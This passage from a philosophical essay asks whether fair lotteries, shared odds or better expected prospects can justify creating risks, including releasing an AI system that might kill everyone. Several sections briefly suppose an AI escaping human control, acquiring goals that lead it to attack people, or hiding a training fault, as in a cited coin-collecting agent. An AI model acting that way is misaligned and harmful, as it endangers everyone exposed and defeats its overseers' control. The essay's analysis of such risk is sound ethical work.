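Earlier choices also differ in whether they create the danger. A state that buys too few ventilators leaves people exposed to a virus it didn't create, and it might save just as many lives by spending the money on vaccines. Its first-order decision also divided something scarce. The operator creates a new danger, which he could have avoided by leaving a switch alone. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether someone causes a harm or merely fails to prevent it, and some consequentialists think it doesn't matter at all. But both sides can agree that the state and the operator must each defend what they did at the first stage, and that neither can do so by pointing to a fair draw at the second.

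An AI developer deciding whether to release a system is still at the first stage. Suppose it releases the system, the system escapes human control, and a town has a shelter with room for half its people. Officials would be right to draw lots for the places, but their draw would not justify the release. The developer might say that the danger was coming anyway because a rival would have released something similar. If so, its choice would be less like the operator's, but this claim is about the first-order decision and would need its own evidence.

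### Sailors and passengers in one boat

A lottery also requires equal claims, and people's claims may be unequal when somebody created the danger. An American case of 1842 raised the question of whether people in the same danger have equal claims. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, the ship *William Brown* struck an iceberg 250 miles from land in 1841 while sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia. The captain, the whole crew and about half the passengers escaped in two boats, and the other thirty-one passengers went down with the ship. The longboat leaked and was badly overloaded. About a day later, in heavy rain and rough seas, its crew began throwing passengers overboard to lighten it. They killed sixteen passengers and no members of the crew. A passing ship rescued the rest the next morning. Alexander Holmes was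 the only one of these crewmen found in Philadelphia, so he alone stood trial, for manslaughter.

In the full report of *United States v. Holmes*, one of the prosecutors, Dallas, complained that the crew had acted without notice, consultation or lot. He then took what he called "stronger ground", arguing that a seaman must face the perils of the sea before a passenger does. People often remember the case more simply, as saying that Holmes should have drawn lots. The rabbi Michael Abraham tells it that way in *A Moral Dilemma and Types of Lotteries (Column 538)*, where the prosecution argues that Holmes should have held a lottery instead of choosing people arbitrarily.

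Justice Henry Baldwin largely agreed with him. He told the jury that necessity can excuse a killing only if the peril is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no choice except to lose one's own life or take another's. He added that the accused's opinion could not settle whether the necessity existed, because "no man may pass upon his own conduct" when it affects other people's lives. This part of the charge concerns the first-order question of whether anyone had to die.

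Baldwin then considered who should have died. He argued that the boat needed the captain and enough seamen to handle it, or everyone would be lost. But any sailors beyond that number had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers, because their job was to face the dangers of the voyage, whereas the passengers had paid to be carried safely. He concluded that sailors and passengers "cannot be regarded as in equal positions".

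Baldwin recommended lots only after this, for choosing among "those in equal relations". If people can see the disaster coming and have time to consult, he said, they should draw lots, as starving crews did by custom. He could think of no method "so consonant both to humanity and to justice". The charge therefore implies that a single draw among everyone aboard would also have been wrong, because a passenger could have drowned to save a sailor whom the boat didn't need. The spare sailors should have gone first, chosen by lot if not all of them had to go.

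Holmes's lawyers replied that casting lots in a sinking boat at midnight was "easy to suggest, rather difficult to put in practice", and that the crew had followed a more humane rule by keeping married couples together and saving the women. They also argued that the disaster had returned everyone to a state of nature, in which all were equal and Holmes "was no longer a sailor, but a drowning man". Baldwin rejected the second argument when Holmes asked for a new trial. He thought it senseless to release sailors from their duty to protect passengers just when passengers most needed protection.

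The first reply is weaker than it sounds, for a reason Abraham gives in a different context. He is responding to the suggestion that physical strength is a natural lottery, so letting the strong survive is as fair as rolling dice. He objects that whoever proposes such a rule can already see who will win, and that the outcome really depends on the power to impose the rule on others. The crew's rule had the same fault. It was kind to married couples, but it also spared every member of the crew, who were the ones applying it.

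The jury took about sixteen hours to convict Holmes and recommended mercy. Baldwin could have sent him to prison for three years but gave him six months and a fine of $20. The lenient sentence fits the fact that Holmes, unlike the operator in case B, had not chosen to put anyone in danger.

That fact also limits what we can learn from the case about people who create risks. The sailors' duty came from their job, and nobody on board had caused the iceberg. But the case shows that people can face the same danger without having equal claims to escape it, since Holmes was as cold, wet and likely to drown as anyone else in the boat. Baldwin said that two people with no special duties to each other may struggle for the only means of safety when they are in danger "by accident, not attributable to either", but he did not say what happens when one of them caused the accident.

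### Responsibility as a tie-breaker

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), the philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a man who maintains his car well and always drives carefully. One day, through bad luck, the car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows up the car with the driver inside. The driver has done nothing culpable, but McMahan thinks he should be the one to die, because he chose to "set a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes and knew that this carried a tiny risk to others.

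McMahan would say that the driver is liable to be killed, meaning that, because of what he has done, the pedestrian would not wrong him by killing him in self-defence. He is liable because he was doing something that put other people at risk and she was not. His liability doesn't depend on his being the only one who could have prevented the accident, since she could have prevented it too by staying at home. McMahan admits that the moral difference between them is fairly slight, but the harm can't be divided, and he thinks it fairer for the driver to bear all of it than for the pedestrian to do so.

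McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, states the principle more generally. Suppose one of two people must suffer a great, indivisible harm, and the only relevant difference between them is that one is very slightly responsible for the situation. On McMahan's view, that person is liable to suffer the harm. If he is right, there is no need to toss a coin, because the difference in responsibility already determines who should suffer it.

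The result seems harsh, and McMahan acknowledges the "glaring disproportion" between the driver's tiny responsibility and the loss of his life. He replies that liability is different from desert. A person who deserves to suffer deserves it whether or not anyone has to suffer, and whatever other people have done. Liability arises only when a harm must fall on someone. The driver doesn't deserve to die, and if the car could be stopped without hurting anyone, it would be wrong to hurt him.

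Whether the harm can be divided also matters. In another of McMahan's examples, a person who is minimally responsible for a threat will paralyse you unless you paralyse him. If that is the only choice, he is liable to be paralysed completely. But if you could save yourself in a way that left him able to use his arms but made you lose a finger, you would have to accept that loss. You would have to do so only because his responsibility is minimal, and would not have to give up the finger if he had been trying to paralyse you.

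One could accept that responsibility matters and still find it odd that a tiny amount of it should settle who bears the burden. Perhaps the driver and the pedestrian should draw lots, with the odds tilted slightly against the driver. Elster describes a similar lottery for places at West German medical schools, in which applicants' chances were proportional to their points. A weighted lottery would be better for the driver, but the pedestrian would still face almost half the risk of bearing a burden that resulted from something the driver did for his own purposes. On either view, a fair lottery would be a mistake because the driver and the pedestrian should not have equal chances.

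A much older version of the idea that the person responsible should suffer appears in the Book of Jonah. Sailors caught in a storm cast lots to find out who had brought it on them, and when the lot fell on Jonah they threw him into the sea. The lots were meant to reveal a fact, not to choose between people with equal claims. Abraham cites a medieval Jewish text, *Sefer Hasidim*, which distinguishes a storm that strikes one ship while others sail on calm water from a storm that strikes them all. The first gives some sign that somebody on board is the cause. The second gives none, and the text forbids casting lots in that case. Few people now would use lots to find out who was responsible for a danger, but the sailors were right to think that the question of responsibility came before the question of equal chances.

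### When the creators are exposed too

If an AI system killed everyone, its developers would die too, but sharing the risk doesn't put them in the same position as people who didn't choose it. Suppose the operator in case C lives next to his machine, so that eleven people now have a 10% chance of dying. His neighbours might take some comfort from this, since he probably believes what he says about the risk and has a strong reason to maintain the machine well. But Maria's chance of dying is still 10%, and she still had no say. If the machine explodes, the operator has bad option luck, because he chose the gamble, whereas Maria has bad brute luck.

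The operator's own exposure therefore doesn't give him the same claim to be spared as his neighbours have. If one person had to be killed in place of the others, under McMahan's principle it would be the operator. Baldwin's charge to the jury supports a similar conclusion, since he refused to treat people as equals merely because they faced the same danger at sea.

It makes little difference if the developers are careful, since the driver in McMahan's example was careful too. McMahan does excuse a man who presses "send" on his phone without knowing that a villain has rigged it to set off a bomb. Using a phone doesn't normally endanger anyone, so the man could not have foreseen the harm and is not responsible for it. AI developers can't claim that catastrophe is unforeseeable when some of them have warned the public, and even their own investors, that it might happen.

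A laboratory's chief executive counts as a creator of the risk, but it is less clear whether an engineer who works on one small part of a model does, or a customer who pays a monthly subscription. McMahan's account of liability in war faces a similar problem. Seth Lazar objects that if slight responsibility is enough, many ordinary civilians will be liable to attack because they voted for the government or paid its taxes. McMahan replies that liability also depends on how much a person contributes to a threat, how foreseeable the harm is, and whether others are more responsible. A single taxpayer's contribution to a war is negligible and compelled. A subscriber to an AI service chooses to pay, but her contribution is also tiny, so on this view she belongs with the bystanders. The engineer's case is harder and would depend on what she worked on and what she knew.

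McMahan's principle cannot be used to distribute the harm itself in an all-or-nothing disaster, because the developers can't be made to suffer it in place of everyone else. It also doesn't give anyone a reason to harm them beforehand, because this kind of liability exists only when somebody has to be harmed, and nobody has to be if the company keeps its system off the market.

The principle may be more useful for deciding who should pay for safety. A company that delays a release to make it safer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over its competitors, but releasing it sooner exposes other people to more risk. McMahan is writing about self-defence and does not discuss this choice, but his reasoning about the driver suggests that the company has the weaker complaint, since it wants to set something dangerous in motion. The financial cost of a delay can also be divided, unlike the harm to the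 driver or the pedestrian, so the public could pay part of it if it seemed too much for the company to bear alone.

Delaying the release could also harm people outside the company. A patient who has put nobody at risk might die waiting for a drug that the system could help discover. Her claim to the drug is a much better reason to release the system than the company's profits or its willingness to share the danger, but it must be weighed against the claims of everyone the release might kill.

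## Is a risk that everyone shares a lottery?

Suppose a bus driver with forty passengers takes a shortcut across a frozen lake. Everyone gets home early if the ice holds and drowns if it breaks. Each passenger faces the same risk, but nobody would praise the driver for being fair, because he had no way to expose them unequally.

Now suppose that the driver keeps to the road, the bus breaks down in a blizzard, and the rescue helicopter has room for only thirty-nine passengers, so they all draw lots for the seats. Equal chances are an achievement here, because the strongest passengers could have pushed their way on board, or the pilot could have left behind whomever he liked least. Each passenger can have a seat only if somebody else goes without, so the loser will ask why she was left behind instead of one of the others, and the draw explains why. Passengers crossing the lake aren't competing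 with each other in this way. If the ice breaks and one of them drowns, her death doesn't save anyone else, and her family will ask why the driver left the road.

A lottery selects, which means that some people win because others lose. When passengers draw lots for a place on a helicopter, one passenger's loss is good news for the rest. An all-or-nothing risk is more like crossing ice together in a bus, where if one passenger goes through, they all do. Such a risk selects nobody, so it doesn't settle any competition between claims, and everyone is equally exposed without the person who creates the risk having to do anything to make it so.

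Decision theorists call any option with uncertain results a "lottery". In that sense the driver does enter his passengers in a lottery, as the operator in case C does with the ten islanders. But the term doesn't imply fairness, since it also covers a man's choice to put his family's savings into a single company.

We also can't infer anything about the driver's attitude to his passengers from their equal odds. Stone values a public coin toss partly because it gives the loser evidence that the allocator was impartial. But even a driver who detested one passenger would have exposed her to the same danger as the others.

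A real AI catastrophe might kill most people but leave some alive. It would then have winners and losers, as a lottery does, but survival would probably depend on where people lived, what they owned and whom they knew rather than on a fair draw.

### Reasons for the losers

Even a draw that does select, with equal odds, can be hard to justify to the person who loses. In *Good Reasons for Losers*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) imagines an allocator with one indivisible good to give and two claimants, Y and Z, who need it urgently and have equally strong claims. Everyone knows the allocator is impartial. The claimants can't agree to a procedure beforehand, so the allocator has to choose one and may have to defend it later to whoever loses. Spiekermann compares four procedures that each give Y and Z even odds, as far as anyone knows.

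The allocator could toss a coin or use the dates on which the claimants, Y and Z, were conceived. Suppose exactly one of them has an even date, it is equally likely to be either, and an easy test will show which. The allocator could give the good to the person with the even date. Alternatively, the allocator could test only Y, giving the good to Y if his date is even and to Z otherwise.

The remaining procedure relies on an old lottery. Dutch universities used to allocate places on some oversubscribed courses by lot. Spiekermann supposes that each applicant received a number, which determined whether they went to Amsterdam or Groningen, and that Y and Z both got the city they wanted. Twenty-five years later, when nobody remembers the numbers, the allocator looks them up and gives the good to whoever had the lower number. Z loses because hers was one of the highest in the country.

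If Z loses the coin toss, the allocator can truthfully tell her that she could easily have won, since the slightest change in the throw would have reversed the result. The allocator can't say this to someone who loses because of their own conception date, since conception on another day would almost certainly have involved a different sperm and produced a different person. If only Y's date decides the result, this problem affects only Y, because Z could have won without being any different. Y therefore has a stronger complaint if he loses than Z has if she does.

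The university number causes a milder problem. With a lower number, Z would still have been born with the same genes, but she would have studied in another city, made other friends and become quite a different person. Spiekermann thinks that "you could easily have won" would mean little to her.

He turns these judgments into four conditions that depend on what he calls a "converse world", a possible world in which the winner and loser have changed places and the allocator has used the same lottery correctly.

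| Condition | What it requires | Procedures that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Preservation | Whoever loses could have won while remaining the same person, and this was reasonably likely | Both uses of conception dates, though only for Y when only his date counts |
| Easy Reversal | Some converse world is close to the actual one | None of the four |
| Psychological Similarity | In nearby converse worlds, the winner is psychologically similar to the actual loser | Both uses of conception dates, and the university number |
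| Symmetry | The design does not make this similarity greater for one possible loser than for the other | The use of Y's date alone |

"Easily" here refers to how small a change would have reversed the result, not to the odds. Someone who loses a draw with a thousand tickets could easily have won it, though she was very unlikely to. The different result must also have been possible in the "same lottery". The allocator can't console Z by saying that a clerk might have mixed up the names, or that the rule might have favoured high numbers, because neither possibility is a reason to accept the lottery the allocator actually used.

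Spiekermann gives two reasons why Z should care how much the winner would have resembled her. The first is that we respect people as the individuals they are. He imagines a Republican who tells his former partner, a Democratic activist, that they would have made a great couple without her politics. The man is wishing for a different person, and an allocator who tells Z that she would have won if she had led another life makes a similar mistake. The second reason is that Z went into the decision thinking that she might win, and then learned that an old number had ruled it out for twenty-five years. Spiekermann calls her disappointment "retroactive disillusion".

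Other writers on lotteries have thought the timing of the random event makes no difference. Elster, for example, holds that one random event anywhere in the chain is enough to make the final decision random. Spiekermann agrees that this is mathematically correct, and concedes that the university number is fair because it treats Y and Z alike. But he thinks a fair lottery can still give the loser a poor reason to accept the result, so an allocator who has a coin should toss it.

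The philosopher Johann Frick doubts that this difference matters. A scratch card is a winner or a loser from the moment it leaves the printer. Frick sees no reason to prefer a ticket in a truly random draw with the same odds, and no good reason to refuse to swap one for the other if somebody adds a little cash. Henning's castaway similarly had no reason to prefer a coin toss to a name already written on a piece of paper. Spiekermann replies that people can reasonably care how an outcome comes about. He adds that the buyer of a losing scratch card could easily have picked a different one.

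Frick seems to be right about what a ticket is worth before the draw. Spiekermann is more concerned with what we can say to the loser afterwards, and a true answer can matter to her even if she would not have given up anything for it in advance. But such an answer probably doesn't matter very much. If the choice were between a biased coin that gave Z a 40% chance and the old university numbers, which gave even odds, Z would have good reason to ask for the numbers. Spiekermann can accept this, because he asks allocators to prefer the lottery with the better reason only when other things are equal.

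### Randomness that nobody wanted

An allocator who tosses a coin wants the result to be random. Spiekermann contrasts this with what he calls social risk, which arises when an action, such as a vaccination programme, is likely to benefit people but may harm some of them. The randomness is then a by-product of something people do for other reasons. He describes it as an unavoidable feature of such projects, but the projects themselves may be avoidable, as the drive across the lake was.

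We can often tell the two kinds of randomness apart by asking whether the decision-maker would want to know the result in advance. A doctor's coin toss is fair because the doctor can't foresee how the coin will land. A doctor who could foresee it could use the toss to favour a patient. The bus driver, however, would want to know whether the ice will hold, and not knowing is a reason to stay on the road. A company with an AI system that might be dangerous would also want to know whether it is.

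People can also choose randomness out of favouritism. Suppose an allocator can give a good to Y or hold a draw between Y and Z, but cannot give it directly to Z. Spiekermann points out that an allocator who secretly favours Z would hold the draw. Something similar could happen with a shared risk. An elderly executive with an incurable illness has fewer years to lose than a healthy child, and might gain more from a system that could discover a cure. If he releases the system for that reason, he favours people like himself, even though he and the child face the same odds.

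Spiekermann thinks we owe reasons to the victims of a social risk as well as to the losers of a lottery. The best answer we could give a victim is that the result could easily have gone the other way, in which case she would have benefited, and that we would have given the same answer to the people who did benefit had they been harmed instead.

Spiekermann applies this to a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, in which we can save many people in the American Midwest only by harming one person in California. One way is to spin a giant roulette wheel that will kill one of 40 million Californians, each of whom has the same objective chance of dying. The other way will leave one Californian quadriplegic. Genes already determine who that will be, but nobody knows who it is. Otsuka thinks that spinning the wheel is harder to justify. Spiekermann questions this, because the wheel's victim could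 easily have escaped and the other victim never could. He claims only that this might outweigh the difference between death and paralysis.

He also doesn't think such a statement is enough to justify a risk, since it is only one mark of a good reason. The operator in case B could truthfully make the same statement to his victim's family, and it would answer their complaint no better than equal odds did.

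### A trained system and a covered coin

Spiekermann does not discuss AI, and he might not accept extending his argument to it. But suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that its new system will kill everyone, releases it anyway, and the system kills everyone. Could the company have told the victims that they could easily have survived?

Whether a shared risk is a lottery depends on when its outcome was settled. Most of a system's training ends before its release. If training has given the system goals that will lead it to attack people once it has the means, the outcome is already settled by the day of release, though still unknown. The 10% figure would then measure only the company's uncertainty. The coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe had its fault from the day its training ended, though the researchers discovered it only later.

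Spiekermann defines objective chance by the widest evidence that people have or could obtain. Nobody could measure a well-thrown coin, the air and the floor precisely enough to predict how the coin will land, so its chance of landing heads is one half even if the laws of nature determine everything. Once it has landed under a hand, the chance that it is heads is either zero or one, because somebody could lift the hand and look. The definition therefore avoids the objection that, in a deterministic world, a coin in the air is no more open than a finished AI system.

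Under this definition, a finished system resembles the covered coin to the extent that people could predict its behavior by examining it. Developers can already test a system and study its internal workings, though not well enough to be certain what it will do. A developer who releases a system without doing so is risking other people's lives on an outcome they could have tried to predict. MacKay and Cohn deny that an allocator can make claims equal by refusing to investigate them. Similarly, a developer can't make a settled outcome open by refusing to examine the system.

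However, part of the outcome may still be undetermined at release. What a system does also depends on who uses it, what they ask for and which other systems it encounters, and some of this may be as hard to predict as a coin toss. Chance also affects training. Developers usually start from random numbers and feed in the data in a random order, so a second attempt with the same method would have produced a slightly different system. If that system would have been harmless, the victims could easily have survived. They would also have been much the same people, since training takes months rather than twenty-five years. The company would therefore have a better answer for them than the allocator had for Z when she lost because of her university number.

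If the method produces dangerous systems almost every time, as pessimists like Soares fear, different random numbers would not have saved anyone. Nobody knows whether it does, so the company could not honestly assure people that they ever had a chance.

Even if the outcome was open, the company could not tell its victims everything that a lottery's organizer can tell the losers. The organizer can tell a loser that she might have won, and that in the converse world, where she and the winner change places, the organizer would have given the winner the same answer. After an extinction there is no winner to change places with, so the company could say only that everyone might have survived.

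If everyone died, there would also be nobody left to hear the justification. Spiekermann is especially concerned with people who have to live with the result. Frick gives the example of a vaccine that kills some of the children who receive it. Spiekermann changes it so that those children survive in constant pain, because the need for good reasons is then easier to see. But he doesn't think a victim's death ends the obligation to justify what happened to her. We can give her the reason before she dies, or ask what we could truthfully have told her. He also suggests that people may demand in advance the reasons they would be entitled to afterwards. If so, an AI developer would have to justify the risk to everyone alive before the release, when they can still ask why the developer doesn't keep the system switched off.

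### The gamble and the cull

A reader of the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared a shared risk of extinction with a lottery that selects its victims. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what would be best for people already alive. On his simplest model, launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would raise their average life expectancy even if the risk of extinction were just below 97%, because success could let them live for about 1,400 years. He adds in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the fraction of humanity expected to die at the launch.

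In a comment beneath the paper, the reader used this footnote to construct a second deal. In Bostrom's deal, the gamble, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the reader's deal, the cull, 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The two deals have equal value in the model. If the 3% are a random sample, each person can expect 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years, under either deal. That is slightly more than the 40 years that Bostrom assumes people have left on average without superintelligence.

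The reader believes that people would overwhelmingly find the cull reprehensible, and argues that the gamble is worse. The cull would leave about 250 million people, who could have children and carry on much of what we value. The gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the cull, so only someone with purely selfish motives could accept the gamble and reject the cull. The reader also tries to answer two other reasons for preferring the gamble. If it seems fairer because everyone faces the same risk, a random draw can decide who survives the cull. If the cull seems cruel because it would separate families, the draw can pick large groups of relatives and friends.

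Bostrom replied that the model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that he did not mean it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the extra years are distributed and whether each additional year is worth as much as the last. His later models include some of these factors. He also suggested that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of humanity differently from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the two scored the same on a given set of measures of their consequences. He noted that a random draw would equalise people's chances but leave their actual lifespans radically unequal, which some egalitarians would object to.

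The reader answered that the later models change only the percentages. By the reader's calculation, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching is optimal under one of these models when the risk is still 32%. The corresponding cull would kill about a third of humanity.

Bostrom's contrast between killing people and allowing progress to continue is not much help to a developer. A government that declines to ban a technology may merely be allowing progress, but a company that launches a system is acting, as the operator is when he starts his machine. The cull could also happen without anyone setting out to kill, if the launch itself killed a random 97% of people as a side effect, as the footnote allows. It would then involve no more deliberate killing than the gamble, and it would still be horrible.

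Bostrom's point about unequal lifespans is a better reason to distinguish the cull from the gamble. A victim of the cull loses her life while others gain more than a thousand years from the launch that kills her. In the gamble, either everyone gets the long life or no one does, so nobody gains from a launch that kills someone else. Much of what is wrong with the cull is that it sacrifices some people for the benefit of others. Someone who condemns it for that reason can consistently think less badly of the gamble, even though the gamble would probably leave nobody alive. The reader's argument instead rests on the assumption that the cull is wrong because of its result, which would make a deal with a worse result at least as wrong.

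This is easier to see when the risk is small. If the figure were one in a thousand, the cull would kill about eight million people, and few of us would accept that in exchange for very long lives for everyone else. Some people who would reject the cull might still accept a shared one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction for the same benefit. They may be giving too little weight to future generations, as the reader would say, but they aren't contradicting themselves.

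The reader therefore hasn't proved that the gamble is as wrong as the cull. The comparison is much more damaging to the defence that the gamble is acceptable because everyone faces the same odds. Everyone would also face the same odds in a cull if a properly random draw decided who survived. The organisers could truthfully tell each victim that she could easily have won, and the draw would meet all four of Spiekermann's conditions, but the cull would still be an atrocity.

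A defender of the gamble can still object that, unlike the cull, it selects nobody and sacrifices nobody for anyone else's benefit. That is true, but it also makes the gamble unlike a fair lottery, so the defender needs another justification for putting people at risk when the developer could have left them alone.

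## Can good odds for each person justify creating a risk?

A developer could argue that the risk is a good bet for everyone exposed to it, rather than that it is fair. Patients accept a small chance of dying in surgery because they expect to be better off with the operation than without it. If releasing an AI system would improve every person's prospects in the same way, it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone could object.

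Contractualists disagree about what it takes to justify a risk to each person. Ex ante contractualists measure a person's complaint by the prospects an act gives her beforehand, whereas ex post contractualists measure it by what the act does to her. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James, 2012) recommends the ex ante version, which Johann Frick developed further in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Scanlon began with the ex post version but later changed his position and credited an early draft of Frick's article, as Rüger's critique of Frick, *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), notes.

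### A million children

Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying of the virus because the vaccine fails completely. Each child's outcome under Vaccine 2 is independent of the others'.

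Rüger works through the choice for a single child, Ann. If a life in full health counts as 10, a life with one paralysed leg as 8, and death as 0, then Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8 for certain, while Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average, which is 99.9% of 10. Someone who cared only about Ann would therefore choose Vaccine 2, and would still do so if the paralysed leg were a much smaller loss, as long as the loss was more than 0.01.

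Every other child is in the same position, so Frick concludes that the doctors should give them all Vaccine 2. The rule behind this is the ex ante Pareto principle, that we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any alternative would. Whatever happens afterwards, the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child given what they knew, which they couldn't say if they had chosen Vaccine 1.

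This argument requires Ann's odds to be good, but they don't have to be the same as anyone else's. Suppose a new vaccine has a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 for half the children and 1 in 5,000 for the rest. Every child is safer than with Vaccine 2, so by Frick's reasoning the doctors should use it. Now suppose another vaccine gives every child the same 40% chance of dying. Ann's average falls to 6, so the doctors should use Vaccine 1 instead.

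On this view, equal chances are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify creating a risk. A doctor tosses a coin for a kidney because it gives the patients equal chances, but here the only justification is that each child's prospects improve. A developer who relies on Frick's argument has to show that people's prospects will improve, and the fact that everyone shares the risk equally does not show this.

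The vaccine case also differs from an AI release because the doctors, unlike the AI developer, did not create the danger. Vaccine 2 cuts each child's risk from 100% to 0.1%, and the children it fails die of the virus. The ex ante Pareto principle does not account for this difference, because it compares options only by the prospects they offer.

The principle looks much more attractive when the people in danger were already dying, as in the virus example. Suppose instead that a million healthy children have a mild allergy that brings their lives down from 10 to 9.9. A drug would cure the allergy but kill 1 child in 1,000. With the drug, each child gets 9.99 on average, so the principle implies that we should give it, even though about a thousand healthy children would die. Most parents would refuse. They do accept much smaller risks for small benefits, such as when they drive their children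 to the beach, so the principle isn't absurd.

### About a thousand deaths

Vaccine 2 has a failure rate of 0.1%, so about 1,000 of the million children will die because it fails to protect them. The chance that no child will die is so small that the doctors can treat at least one death as certain. Sophia Reibetanz argued in "Contractualism and Aggregation" (1998) that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person has a complaint based on the full size of the harm, even if we can't say in advance who it will be. On this view, the doctors must compare a death with a paralysed leg. The paralysed leg is the smaller burden, and contractualists don't add up burdens across people, so the doctors should choose Vaccine 1.

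Ex ante contractualists reply that this reasoning would forbid much of ordinary life. If airliners fly for long enough, one will crash into the house of somebody who has never flown. By this reasoning, nobody should fly, because her death is a far greater burden than any single traveller would bear by taking the train. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles which really avoid aggregation work only for a few odd cases, and that if we extended them to everyday conduct that puts others at some risk, "they would rule out all action".

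An ex post contractualist might answer that people can't be expected to guard against every tiny danger. James accepts that the strain of constant caution is a real objection to a strict principle, but doubts that it could outweigh somebody's objection to dying early. He thinks the strain counts for more when we compare it with a risk of death instead of the death itself.

Fried does not support the ex ante view, however. She concludes that many of the principles contractualists have proposed reduce to aggregation "by a different name". James recognises this danger, writing that if contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses across people.

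Rüger suggests that ex post contractualists could avoid forbidding so much by appealing to other values. They could say that Vaccine 1 minimises the strongest complaint, but that leaving a million children with one working leg would be too great a loss of well-being overall. On the scale used for Ann, that loss is 2 million units, compared with about 10,000 for a thousand deaths. Rüger has misgivings about this, because a theory isn't worth much if its defenders appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. But he points out that Frick does the same.

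Frick compares individual complaints in a case about miners. Jones is trapped underground and will die unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because Jones's complaint against certain death is much stronger than any worker's complaint against two extra percentage points of risk. With 1,000 other workers, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, but no worker's complaint would be stronger, so his theory would still favor rescuing Jones. Frick admits that at some number of expected deaths his theory "goes too far", and that we should then also consider the greater loss of life.

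Frick thinks ex post contractualists would let Jones die even when there are only 100 other workers, since two deaths are worse than one. But two is the average number of deaths to expect without the safety work, and Rüger denies that ex post contractualists have to treat it as certain. They can take into account that the chance of at least two workers dying for lack of the work is only about 60%. On his version of the view, how bad the worst-off person's loss would be and how likely anyone is to suffer it both matter.

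In "Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk" (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton objects to an idea that both camps share, that we should act in whatever way minimises the strongest individual complaint. He argues that in some cases involving risk, this idea has implausible results whether we judge complaints ex ante or ex post. The ban on flying is an example of the ex post problem. For an ex ante example, suppose a government can either save one man's finger or remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of 100 million people. The man's complaint about losing a finger is stronger than any one person's complaint about the risk, so this idea implies that the government should save the finger, although about a hundred people will die as a result.

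Accepting a risk in advance doesn't settle what we owe to the people it harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive a reasonable amount of compensation. If the practice was justifiable to a woman beforehand and nobody was careless, it is unclear what complaint she has if it injures her. An ex ante contractualist might reply that a promise of compensation improves everyone's prospects, so people could reasonably reject a risky practice that didn't include one. That reply would work for air crashes, but nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction, so an AI developer would have to make the odds good enough without promising compensation.

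### Victims who are already doomed

Frick's argument depends on what the doctors know about each child. Vaccine 3 would leave 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail in 1,000 others because of their genes, and the doctors know which ones. About as many children would die as with Vaccine 2, but Frick thinks the doctors may not use Vaccine 3 when Vaccine 1 is available, because those 1,000 children have a complaint against certain death. As he puts it, "we know that someone will die" with Vaccine 2, whereas with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die".

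Rüger adds a vaccine case that falls between these two. The doctors tested every child and found exactly 1,000 for whom the vaccine would fail, but their computer system broke down before anyone saw the names. Which children will die is already fixed, but as far as anyone can tell, each child's chance of dying is 1 in 1,000.

| Vaccine | Deaths | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
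|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paralyses one leg | None | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2: may fail in any child | About 1,000 | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |
| 3: fails in 1,000 known children | 1,000 | Certain death | Death |
| Rüger's: fails in 1,000 unknown children | 1,000 | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |

Frick's view commits him to allowing the doctors to use Rüger's vaccine. He considers a similar case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive, and he thinks the doctors may vaccinate without testing. They can tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help, given the evidence they could get at a reasonable cost.

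Rüger finds it implausible that the missing names should matter so much. Suppose the doctors are about to use his vaccine when they recover the data showing which 1,000 children it would fail. They could switch to another vaccine of the same kind, which would fail a different 1,000 children whom nobody can identify. He thinks they clearly should not, because the vaccines are equally good and switching would just favour one group of doomed children over another. If learning the names is no reason to switch, he argues, we shouldn't judge the vaccine with known victims differently from the one with unknown victims.

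In a more disturbing example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the others of very heavy glass. You must decide whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing its occupant, or at the other 25, where flying glass will slightly but permanently disfigure the hostages and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds say you should save her, because nobody else's complaint comes close to hers.

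Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. A hostage can expect 9.62 on average if the villain shoots at that box, and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore implies that you should let him kill the person in the ordinary box. With only ten hostages, it would imply that you should save that person. So the number of people who would suffer a slight injury determines whether somebody dies, and Rüger objects that contractualists set out to avoid this kind of aggregation.

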